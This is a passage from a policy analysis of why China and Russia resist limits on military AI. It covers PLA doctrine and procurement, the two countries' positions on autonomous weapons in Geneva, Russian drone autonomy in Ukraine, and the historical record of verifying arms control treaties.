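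The official texts tend to present falling behind as a danger and intelligentization as an opportunity to catch up. In November 2020 a defense ministry spokesperson said China had to "seize the initiative of the world's military revolution". That month Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, wrote more candidly that the PLA's intelligent development had only just begun and that its mechanized and informatized development was still insufficient. But Wu added that while the West had led earlier military revolutions, in this one the PLA's "gap in technology is not (that) big".

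### What a cap would take away

If Xu's formula guides the whole force, a limit on AI would affect not only robots but also ships, satellites and missiles, which are supposed to get their future advantage from the software that connects them. A PLA planner could therefore see a cap on AI as a limit on modernization as a whole, and so a greater loss than a ban on one type of missile.

Another objection can be inferred from the doctrine and Wu's remark. A cap that held China and the United States to the same level of AI would leave the Americans with their aircraft carriers, submarines and combat experience, and would halt the contest in which China thinks it started closest to even.

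A training ceiling would also affect the PLA through its suppliers. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick (2026) argue that China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories, not the government, and that slowing those laboratories would therefore slow the military. They are defending US export controls, but their reasoning applies equally to a treaty. PLA units now request models by name from DeepSeek, whose R1 would have exceeded the ceiling in the draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory sought sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the most that the draft would allow without monitoring, for research with DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

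Yet a ceiling on AI capability could benefit China. American companies train the most capable models, so a ceiling set near the frontier would stop them first and give Chinese companies time to catch up. The doctrine gives the PLA a strong reason to refuse limits on AI in general, but less reason to refuse one that mostly restrains the United States. A PLA planner's view of a particular proposal would depend on how high the ceiling was and whether the planner believed the Americans would respect it.

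### A ban on use, and a narrow definition

On April 13, 2018, the Chinese delegation in Geneva announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked what this covered, the delegation replied that it did not support a ban on development or production. China had still gone further than the United States and Russia, which rejected any negotiation of new law. Kania noted that, on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

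The proposal would have banned only the use of the weapons in battle. A state could still have designed them, bought thousands and trained its forces with them. If it then sent them into battle, the other parties could have done little except retaliate.

China's earlier position was not much stricter. In December 2016 it had supported a binding protocol similar to the one on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits using or transferring the lasers but not developing them. Its position paper of April 2018 omitted that support and warned against prejudging the talks in ways that might "impede the development of AI technology". China made its call for a ban on use a few days later.

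The position paper also defined the weapons so narrowly that a ban would have covered very few of them. The delegation kept the definition in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which proposes a legal instrument against "unacceptable" weapons that have all of the following characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
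- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The proposed ban would not apply to a weapon that has an off switch or software that distinguishes a tank from a bus. Few commanders would want a weapon that lacked both. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would mostly cover weapons that nobody could lawfully use. The PLA's own dictionary, in a 2011 entry quoted by Kania, defined an artificially intelligent weapon far more broadly, as any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

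Under the Chinese scheme, "acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they comply with the law and people can suspend them at any time. Each state would choose its own measures for controlling them. The United States similarly supervises itself under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, but China also called for self-restraint in research and development.

In the working paper, China's stated reason for not going further is that a weapon that is autonomous at some points in an attack need not be indiscriminate, so general prohibitions "may undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries" and even their right to peaceful technology. The same objection would apply more strongly to a training cap, which would also cover civilian models. In its *Working paper* (2025), submitted in November of that year, China still called for a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate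 military security needs".

Kania suggested, less generously, that China may have made the 2018 proposal to embarrass the United States and other democracies, whose voters care more about killer robots, while keeping its own options open. PLA theorists do write about using law to restrict an adversary. But the Chinese delegates interviewed for *China's position on autonomous weapons* did not think their definition was narrow. They expected weapons without any human oversight to become possible soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States, so if they were sincere, they were trying to ban a future American weapon.

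### What the PLA has been buying

Procurement documents show that the PLA is spending money on AI as well as writing about it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organizations in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract, while China's military spending runs to several hundred billion dollars a year. The PLA made 1,039 awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about a fifth.

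Eleven of the top fifteen contract winners were state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA. But of the 338 organizations with at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Beijing has encouraged this mixture through military-civil fusion, a policy of opening the defense sector to civilian companies and their technology. Inspectors enforcing a treaty on military AI could therefore have to look for it in hundreds of ordinary offices.

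The requests that the PLA issues before awarding such contracts show more about what it wants. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 of them from the same two years and found requests for specific products that would put the doctrine's main ideas into practice. PLA units asked for software to combine intelligence from several sources by target location, to predict political events from news and social media, and to find American ships and submarines. One system had to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests allowed only three to six months for the work.

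Neither collection includes classified documents, so both probably miss the most important programs. A request also does not show that anyone delivered a working system. The small budgets and short deadlines suggest that the military believes in the doctrine enough to experiment widely, but the documents cannot show that its forces already fight this way.

More recent requests involve large language models, the technology that a training cap would affect most. McFaul and Bresnick found one from August 2025 for a DeepSeek-based system that would translate, extract information and analyze flight paths. Another was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent attack". The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that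 private firms lead in supplying these tools and that some pilot projects are under way.

In its annual report to Congress in December 2025, the Pentagon wrote that progress during 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap" between Chinese and American language models. It listed cyber operations, support for military decisions and propaganda as likely uses. But in the passages quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), it wrote only that military-civil fusion gives the PLA an "opportunity" to adopt private breakthroughs, not that the PLA has adopted them.

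In March 2026, US intelligence agencies called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said it aimed to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. The Cipher Brief, which reported the assessment, cites estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months. It argues that a lead this short hardly matters militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. If that is correct, the officials who refused a six-month pause in 2023 had less of a military advantage to protect than they thought.

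### Doubts about machines and about officers

Not everyone in the PLA expects AI to work as promised. CSET's Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in 2024 and found defense experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that officers could not trust. An earlier CSET study reported that PLA leaders consider their sensor and information networks particularly vulnerable, and suggested that they might respond by putting AI directly into weapons and vehicles so that these could keep operating without a connection. In 2014, the Pentagon had reached the same conclusion about jammed radio links.

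For the Party, that solution creates a problem of control. Kania describes a military that centralizes command and hesitates to give its people much freedom, let alone its machines. Software can also be politically unreliable. A Chinese company took one chatbot offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Kania therefore thought the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons in battle, though it seemed comfortable with having a person supervise a weapon without directing each attack.

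The PLA's distrust of its officers thus makes AI attractive as an adviser, because a machine might correct a weak commander. It also makes autonomy dangerous, because a machine far from headquarters is harder to control than a weak commander. The simplest compromise would be to give senior leaders more AI and keep tight control over the weapons. A rule on use that required human control would easily fit this compromise.

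An officer can have these doubts without favoring a limit on development. Someone who thinks the data are poor will ask for better data, and someone who fears that a system is unpredictable may want several more years of research. Craig Martell was in a similar position at the Pentagon in 2023, when he was frightened of language models but opposed a pause.

### Chinese and American accounts of motive

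Chinese officials say the United States drives the competition. In its 2019 white paper, China accused Washington of pursuing absolute military superiority. In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to the Geneva talks and asked states not to seek absolute military advantage. According to China Daily's summary of the paper, China called on major countries in particular to be prudent and on all countries to keep their weapons under human control.

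Since October 2022, the best evidence for this account has been US export controls on advanced chips. Beijing says Washington wants to suppress China's economic and technological development, according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). CSET's *Silicon Twist* reports that Chinese leaders also worry that dependence on foreign chips limits their military modernization.

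Chip export controls have made it harder for the PLA to get restricted hardware but have not stopped it. The data firm WireScreen analyzed more than 3,800 military tenders from 2019 to 2025. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times, and that nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages, but also a network of shell companies and other intermediaries that kept finding restricted hardware.

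Beijing has also shown that it will pass up good chips. After Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, Chinese officials quietly steered them toward domestic suppliers, and Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by the time of The Cipher Brief's report. A government that wants sovereign AI capability has reason to do this, because Washington can withdraw an export license at any time. It would probably see a training ceiling proposed by Washington as another export control, one that China itself was being asked to sign.

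The Department of War describes the PLA as central to China's ambition to replace the United States as the world's most powerful nation. It says the PLA measures itself against the United States as its "strong enemy" and expects to be able, by the end of 2027, to win a war over Taiwan. In the preface to its report, the department denies that Washington wants to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" China.

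The procurement records fit both accounts. Software that finds American ships would help China both to invade Taiwan and to defend its own coast. The American record is also ambiguous, because the Pentagon describes its buildup as deterrence while promising to stay ahead. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise in January 2026 to "ensure we lead in military AI". A Chinese reader could reasonably take that as a refusal to accept parity.

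Taken literally, though, China's complaint about absolute advantage supports an equal ceiling, which would deny that advantage to both countries. China has not proposed one. In its 2022 working paper, it instead asked that each country choose its own measures according to its national situation.

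## Russia since 2017: technological sovereignty and the war in Ukraine

On September 1, 2017, less than two months after China published its plan to lead the world in AI, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world". Analysts still quote the remark, usually without its context.

### A lesson in Yaroslavl

Putin was speaking in the Yaroslavl region on the first day of the school year, at a lesson about choosing a career. Organizers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. In his opening remarks, published in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he told them that some countries had far larger populations than Russia and much more effective technology. He said Russia would need "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty.

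Putin said AI brought "colossal opportunities and threats that are difficult to predict now", according to the Associated Press' *Putin* (2017). He added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how. According to GantNews, he said Russia would share AI as it already shared "atomic and nuclear technology". Russia sells nuclear power stations abroad but keeps its warhead designs secret, so the promise was more limited than it sounded. Putin also predicted that drones would fight future wars. In AAP's *Putin* (2017), he says that a side whose drones have been destroyed will have "no other choice but to surrender".

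In *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, the Kyiv military analyst Leonid Sokolov treats the 2017 remark as triumphalist rhetoric. The full passage reads more like worry from a country that did not expect to lead. The remark is weak evidence of policy because it comes from a talk to schoolchildren, but the fear that someone else would monopolize AI reappeared in much more authoritative texts.

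### What Russian diplomats argued in Geneva

In working papers between 2018 and 2021, Russia made four arguments against new rules on autonomous weapons. In 2025 it repeated them almost unchanged to the UN Secretary-General, this time to defend military AI in general.

One Russian argument is that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) states that humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight, "does not need to be modernized or adapted" for these weapons. Russia therefore rejected a binding treaty. It also rejected a moratorium on developing autonomous weapons "and the technologies used to create them". Such a moratorium could have restricted development well beyond weapons, and rejecting it is the closest Russia came in these papers to answering a proposal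 for a training cap.

American diplomats made the same legal argument in 2017, and both governments rely on lawyers to review each new weapon. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews. Russia wants more states to join the protocol, which the United States has never ratified, but opposes any common mandatory procedure for the reviews. *No New Rules Needed*, a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, interprets the Russian position as leaving each state to decide how it holds people accountable. Russia offers "faithful implementation" of existing law, which is unlikely to satisfy American officials who remember Soviet treaty violations.

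Russia also argues that states cannot regulate what they have not defined. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), it objects to "speculative discussions divorced from reality", since no lethal autonomous weapons were yet operating. It asks for a definition that covers future weapons, excludes the highly automated ones already in service, and makes sense to engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. It rejects testing whether the weapon itself identifies the target and gives the order to fire, which is roughly the test in the Pentagon's directive, because that would also cover existing systems.

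A year later, the Russian Federation's *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019) defined these weapons as unmanned equipment "other than ordnance" that works "without any involvement of the operator". Russia also opposed discussing drones in the talks, arguing that they were merely highly automated. A treaty on these terms would not have covered missiles that pick their own targets or the drones on which the armies in Ukraine would soon depend.

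The United States also avoided a definition, proposing in 2017 to identify characteristics instead, but Russia held that states must agree on a definition before discussing restrictions. Because the CCW decides by consensus, Russia could withhold its agreement indefinitely. In 2024 it was still pointing out that no agreed definition existed, and it called any move to another forum counterproductive. In November 2026 it objected even to the word "negotiate".

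Russia claimed in its papers of 2018, 2021 and 2025 that rules would harm civilian technology. China raised the same concern in 2018, while the American papers focused on how the weapons could benefit civilians. Russia does not explain how banning a weapon that seeks out and attacks people would stop a company from building warehouse robots. The objection is stronger against a cap on AI training, which would limit a bank's model as much as an army's.

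Finally, Russia argues that autonomous systems can be more accurate than people. This resembles the American humanitarian case, but Russia offers even less evidence. The 2018 paper compares guided and unguided bombs, but a person normally chooses the target of a guided bomb. The American story of the Thanh Hoa bridge has the same flaw.

The Russian version also, oddly, treats an operator's moral views as a source of human error. According to the 2019 paper, autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that comes from an operator's mistakes, mental and physical state, and "ethical, religious or moral stance". Tired and frightened soldiers do kill civilians by accident. But a soldier's conscience may also stop an unlawful attack, and the paper does not explain why removing it would make attacks more lawful.

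Like the United States, Russia accepts that people should keep control of these weapons, provided each state chooses how. The 2025 submission lists acceptable methods, including familiar ones such as limits on targets, area and duration, or the ability to switch the weapon off. It also lists supervision of the factory and of the weapon's disposal, which would not restrain the weapon in battle.

Moscow and Washington differ most over who should write the rules. Russia calls the REAIM summits, where the United States launched its declaration, destructive. It says Western states invented the criteria for "responsible" use and that international law does not contain them. As early as 2018 it objected to classing weapons as "bad" or "good" according to the politics of a particular group of states. Even so, the two governments have worked together. In September 2026 their delegations removed the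 same clauses from a draft in Geneva, including one on ethics, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *РФ и США исключили ряд пунктов из проекта контроля за военным ИИ* (2026), which cites The Washington Post.

### Technological sovereignty

At home, Putin justifies Russia's AI policy by the need for technological sovereignty, the ability to build and run important technology that no foreign government or company can switch off. In October 2019 he signed a national AI strategy, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*, with goals for 2024 and 2030 meant to make Russia a leading AI power.

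Within a few years American companies dominated large language models, and Putin wanted a more ambitious strategy. He announced it at AI Journey, the annual conference of the state-owned bank Sber. He promised money for supercomputers and called the "monopolistic dominance" of foreign technology in Russia unacceptable, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly*. The revision followed on February 15, 2024. It added definitions of large generative models and of "strong artificial intelligence", according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. Russian policy now covered the kind of model that a training cap would restrict. Gertsen's *Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ* (2026) reports that Putin proposed another update in November 2026.

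In 2022 the defense ministry adopted a concept for how the armed forces should develop and use weapons with AI. Russia cited it in the 2025 submission as part of its case that the armed forces respect humanitarian law. But the submission gives only the title and year, so the concept supports Russia's case far less than the Pentagon's directive supports the American one. Anyone can read in the directive which weapons need senior approval and who may waive that requirement.

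Putin's statements on foreign models have become more explicit about defense. In November 2025 he said that Russia "cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems", calling this a matter of "state, technological, and, I would say, value-based sovereignty" (TASS, *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*). In the same speech he said Russia should rely only on its own technology for state governance, security and law enforcement (TASS, *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions*, 2025). In April 2026 he told a government meeting that only with its own language models could Russia "guarantee security and defense capabilities", but he also recommended the open algorithms that foreign developers share (TASS, *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress*). His idea of sovereignty therefore allows borrowing from abroad. According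 to TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*, Russian companies must carry out the full development cycle so that their own engineers control every parameter.

On November 26, 2026, Putin said he feared that someone abroad might press a button and "everything stops working", or might secretly use the software for their own ends. Kommersant's *Путин* (2026) quotes him recalling that Russia's partners had "simply left" and put businesses in a difficult position, apparently a reference to the Western companies that pulled out after the invasion of Ukraine. He also warned that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people, and said that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behavior of its sovereign models.

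Putin gave these as reasons to build Russian models, but not all of them are reasons to reject a limit. If a cap applied equally to every country, Russia could still train its own models up to that cap, and no foreigner could switch them off. Enforcement would be harder to reconcile with Putin's demand that Russia alone control its models, because a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would have outsiders approve and monitor large training runs.

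Russia is far from sovereign in hardware. Sokolov reports that its industry hopes by 2030 to produce chips with 28-nanometer technology, which dates from 2011, while the leading AI companies use 3-nanometer chips. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers presented what it called the country's most powerful AI platform. It runs on Intel processors and holds up to 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which no one may legally export to Russia. The company's founder admitted earlier that year that "for now, we are on foreign chips".

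### What the war in Ukraine changed

Russia had already refused limits in Geneva before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so the war does not explain the refusal. But the war gave the armed forces a practical use for autonomy, which they would now have to give up if Russia accepted limits.

Most small attack drones depend on a radio link, which the pilot uses to watch the video and steer. The enemy jams the signal, often with equipment on or near the target, so the pilot loses control just before the drone arrives. One remedy is software that tracks the target by its appearance. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and a small onboard computer follows its image and steers the drone the rest of the way.

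This takes very little autonomy. Suppose a jammer cuts the link when the drone is 300 meters from a truck and flying at 100 kilometers an hour. The pilot has already decided that the truck is a lawful target, so the software only has to keep it in view for about eleven seconds. The Pentagon's directive classifies a comparable weapon, a missile that locks on after launch, as semi-autonomous. A drone that loses its link earlier and searches for a target itself is legally different, though it may use the same camera and computer.

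Russian drones have moved some way in that direction. Sokolov describes the V2U, a reconnaissance drone that carries a small Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and parts from Intel and Sony. It can navigate without satellite signals and coordinate with other drones in a swarm. In August 2025 a source in the Russian defense industry told TASS that all new models in the combat zone had automatic target locking and could reach a target "without operator participation", which made them immune to jamming.

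That claim calls for caution because its source was anonymous, worked in the industry that sells the drones, and spoke to a state news agency. Even if it is true of "all new models", it is unclear how many of the drones in use are new. Sokolov gives no figures for how many self-guiding drones Russia has built, how many it has lost or how often they hit, and neither army has much reason to publish honest ones. The evidence shows that Russia uses onboard autonomy in combat and wants more of it, but not how much difference this has made.

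Defense Minister Andrei Belousov set up Rubicon, a unit that hunts Ukrainian drone operators. According to Sokolov, it detects their control signals, combines the data with the help of AI to locate them, and directs artillery at them. Rubicon's success would give Ukraine a reason to adopt autonomy too, because drones that need no control signal would not expose their operators in this way.

In January 2026 Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the general staff, and the defense analyst Ruslan Pukhov wrote that constant surveillance had turned the battlefield into a "total extermination zone" and that the future belonged to cheap, expendable robots. Sokolov presents Rubicon as this doctrine put into practice, though the unit existed before the article. The state armaments program for 2027 to 2036, which the Kremlin finalized in December 2025, is better evidence of policy. It provides for AI in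 air defense, electronic warfare, command systems, unmanned vehicles and strategic nuclear forces. Sokolov takes the last item as a sign of possible experiments with nuclear command and control, but it could also mean maintenance, navigation or torpedo guidance.

The war has had a less visible effect on Russian diplomacy. In a paper sent to the UN in June 2026, Russia still based its case on existing law and missing definitions (Russian Federation, 2026). It also endorsed the Secretary-General's point that AI reduces the danger to frontline soldiers because machines can replace them in dangerous places. Russia's 2019 list of possible uses included guarding power plants and eliminating terrorist groups, but not protecting its own troops.

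All this explains Russia's resistance to weapons rules better than it explains any resistance to a cap on AI training. A drone needs only a small model to follow a truck, so a training cap would hardly affect it.

### Why a state that is behind may still refuse a cap

In theory, Russia has even more reason than China to welcome a cap. A center at Moscow's Higher School of Economics that monitors the government's AI program estimates that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, according to Sokolov. If those two countries stopped at a cap and Russia continued at its present pace, it would catch up in about that time.

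Russian officials evidently do not expect rules to work that way. In the June 2026 paper they wrote that the concept of "responsible" military AI serves to "consolidate the leading positions" of certain countries. They argued that those countries would get complete freedom of action, while the rules would constrain development in countries they considered "undesirable". The officials stated this objection about rules on use. Extending it to a cap is an inference, but a small one, because a cap restricts development directly.

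Russia benefits from a similar bargain, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows it and four other states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids the other members to acquire them. A training cap could divide states similarly if American and Chinese companies kept the powerful models they had already trained and nobody else could train an equivalent. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also give the United States and China the leading roles. It would restrict research, which might otherwise help a latecomer get more out of the permitted computing power. A Russian official could therefore expect even a cap that applied equally to every state to leave Russia behind the United States and China.

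Inspection would also require Russia to reveal hardware that it obtained in breach of export controls, and Russia might then lose the means of getting more. A single fully equipped Delta machine would exceed the draft's limit of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, because the H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. No Russian official has given the risk of exposing this hardware as a reason to refuse limits, and none is likely to. But the June 2026 paper opposes "arbitrary international oversight or discriminatory export control mechanisms" for military AI, and a cap on computing power would need roughly those tools.

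Russia may also want AI to make up for other weaknesses. RIA Novosti's *Россия развивается в условиях демографических вызовов, заявил Путин* (2026) reports that Putin said in November 2026 that Russia was developing amid "serious demographic challenges" and a labor shortage, and that AI offered a real opportunity to overcome these constraints. He was talking about the economy, but the army recruits from the same population, and Sokolov infers that it wants AI partly to replace the technical specialists who left after the invasion. Limits on AI would hurt a country short of soldiers and engineers more than one with plenty of both.

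How far this reason applies to a cap on AI capability depends on which machines Russia needs. If cheap drones with small models can replace most of the missing soldiers, Russia could give up frontier models, which it cannot yet build, in exchange for a cap that restrains its richer rivals. But in April 2026 Putin said that the country's defense depends on its own large language models, which suggests that he would not accept that trade.

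## Distrust of rivals' compliance, and whether AI limits could be checked

John Sherman of the Pentagon suggested in 2023 that a global halt to AI training would be nearly impossible to implement, but he gave no details. The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a federal commission whose vice chairman was Robert Work of the Third Offset, had made a fuller case, though about weapons. Its final report, published in March 2021, advised against any treaty banning autonomous weapons worldwide.

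### The commission's case against a ban

NSCAI's chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, concludes that autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war if engineers test them properly and a person authorizes their use, and that the Pentagon's procedures, including Directive 3000.09, can ensure this. The commissioners see little evidence of similar care in Russia or China. Neither has published an equivalent of the directive, and their procedures are secret, "if they exist at all". Russia sent poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles into combat in Syria. The Chinese company Ziyan advertises its Blowfish A3 drone as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously.

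The first objection to a ban is that autonomous weapons are hard to define. States had been discussing them since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and the commissioners doubted that anyone could write one that was clear and did not cover existing American weapons. Even with a definition, nobody could check compliance without foreign inspectors reading the weapons' code at short notice. The commissioners thought states were unlikely to allow this because it would endanger the security of their weapons.

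They also predicted that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones". A ban would then put the most pressure on the countries that obey international law, including the United States and its allies. If the allies signed and the United States did not, American and allied forces would find it harder to fight together.

The commissioners' evidence for this prediction does not include any treaty that Russia or China had broken. The vehicles in Syria and the exported drones show that both countries want autonomy, but neither had promised to do without it. The prediction also depends on the argument about verification, because if inspectors could catch a violation, Washington would know and could abandon its own promise.

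The commission urged the United States to seek Russian and Chinese pledges that only people would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, though it conceded that nobody could verify such pledges. Even an unverifiable pledge might help, because a country that believes its rivals have not automated their launch decisions has less reason to automate its own. Chinese representatives in unofficial talks had hesitated to make this pledge, but Xi made it in Lima in 2024. The commissioners presumably accepted a weaker standard here than for autonomous weapons because the United States wanted those weapons but had no wish to automate nuclear launches.

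They left open the possibility of regulating particular technologies once states could verify compliance. The NSCAI's summary of the chapter calls arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable" and asks the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to develop verification methods. Critics focused more on the weapons than on verification. In the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*, Noel Sharkey of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots calls the report "shocking and frightening" and warns of grave violations of international law.

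### Biological weapons, missiles and the value of inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the worst precedent for trusting a promise. Britain's draft banned research and provided for on-site inspection. According to CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland, the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program. Once the convention took effect in March 1975, the whole program violated it.

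FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the program by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to Congress by the historian Milton Leitenberg, says it had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. They belonged to the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organization. In May 1990 the American and British governments accused Moscow of running the program. Ken Alibek, a colonel in the program, brought the written denial to Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true," according to CISSM (2013). President Boris Yeltsin told Western leaders about the program in January 1992 and banned it, according to FAS.

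Leitenberg's interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists persuaded him that an American disinformation effort had not influenced the Soviet decision to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. The effort, which he calls "patently counterproductive", may still have made Soviet leaders think the Americans were cheating too.

The Soviet program is strong evidence that a government can hide a huge forbidden effort behind civilian institutions for many years. It is weaker evidence about treaties with inspection, because the convention had no inspectors. It still has none, so old suspicions persist. The State Department's compliance report (2025) covers both Russia and China under the convention. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report found that nobody ever verified that Beijing had dismantled an offensive program that lasted until at least the late 1980s. This lack of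 proof is not evidence that China has a program now.

Inspectors checked compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. Experts developed a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads gave off, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts.

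Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Washington later accused Russia of secretly building and deploying a forbidden missile, the SSC-8, and the Trump administration announced in 2019 that it was leaving the treaty (The Washington Times (2020)). Russia said the missile's range was within the rules and accused the United States of violating the treaty with missile-defense launchers in Europe. If the American charge is right, Russia cheated after inspections ended. American intelligence found the missile without them, but years of complaints did not persuade Moscow to give it up.

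Inspection worked better under New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a Russian missile base, American inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, while covers over the warheads hid their design. The US government judged that Russia was keeping to the limits. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. An official US report quoted in Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* then described "significant gaps" in America's ability to monitor Russian forces. The treaty expired in February 2026.

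Moscow has also corrected a violation under pressure. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, American officials said in the late 1980s that they would not conclude a START agreement until the Soviet Union dealt with a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty on missile defenses. The Soviet government admitted the violation and dismantled the radar.

An American official therefore has good reason to distrust Russian promises. But the record does not show that every treaty with Russia is worthless, and it offers little evidence about China, which never belonged to the INF Treaty or New START.

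### Why governments refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain the lack of treaties, because a country could remove that fear by letting its rival look everywhere. Governments often do not want more inspection, even if it works, because the rival would see much more than the forbidden weapons. It might learn where the country's defenses are weak and use that knowledge in a war.

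A workable treaty therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating and enough secrecy to keep the inspected country safe. Coe and Vaynman express the need for transparency as a condition that must hold if a country is to keep its promise:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the country beyond what it would have after punishment, and G is what the new weapon would be worth to it, measured from the same baseline. The attempt costs k, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what the country expects to lose by cheating, since the deal ends if the weapon appears or the rival notices the attempt. The right side is what it expects to gain, minus the cost. Better detection raises the left side, but it may also expose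 more secrets.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can prevent a deal. Suppose a country would gain 24 by cheating undetected, but would lose the deal, worth 6 to it, if caught. If inspectors detect cheating with probability x, the average gain from cheating is 24(1 − x) and the average loss is 6x. These are equal when x is 0.8, so the rival demands a detection probability of at least 0.8. But inspection also exposes secrets, which does 10x of harm to the inspected country. That country will accept inspection only if the harm is no more than the deal's value of 6, so it allows a detection probability of at most 0.6, and no level of inspection satisfies both countries.

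| Detection probability | Net value to the inspected country if exposure costs 10x | Net value if exposure costs 5x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.8 | −2 | 2 |

If engineers find a less revealing inspection method that reduces the country's gain by only 5x, inspection at x = 0.8 reduces it by 4 and leaves a gain of 2. A deal becomes possible even though the countries trust each other no more than before.

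Something similar happened in the INF talks. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The United States later proposed limiting access to one production facility and using a sensor that could recognize a forbidden missile leaving it without revealing details of the permitted ones. Negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged that detection would be good enough.

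A government may fear inspectors even when it has no forbidden weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office, which was also responsible for concealing weapons programs. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and Washington was trying to overthrow Saddam, so his resistance was reasonable too. Senior American officials took it as evidence of guilt. American officials could make the same mistake if China refused to open a data center to inspectors.

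Militaries can be as keen to hide their weaknesses as their weapons. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. Russia would have a similar problem if inspectors asked where its military got its Nvidia chips.

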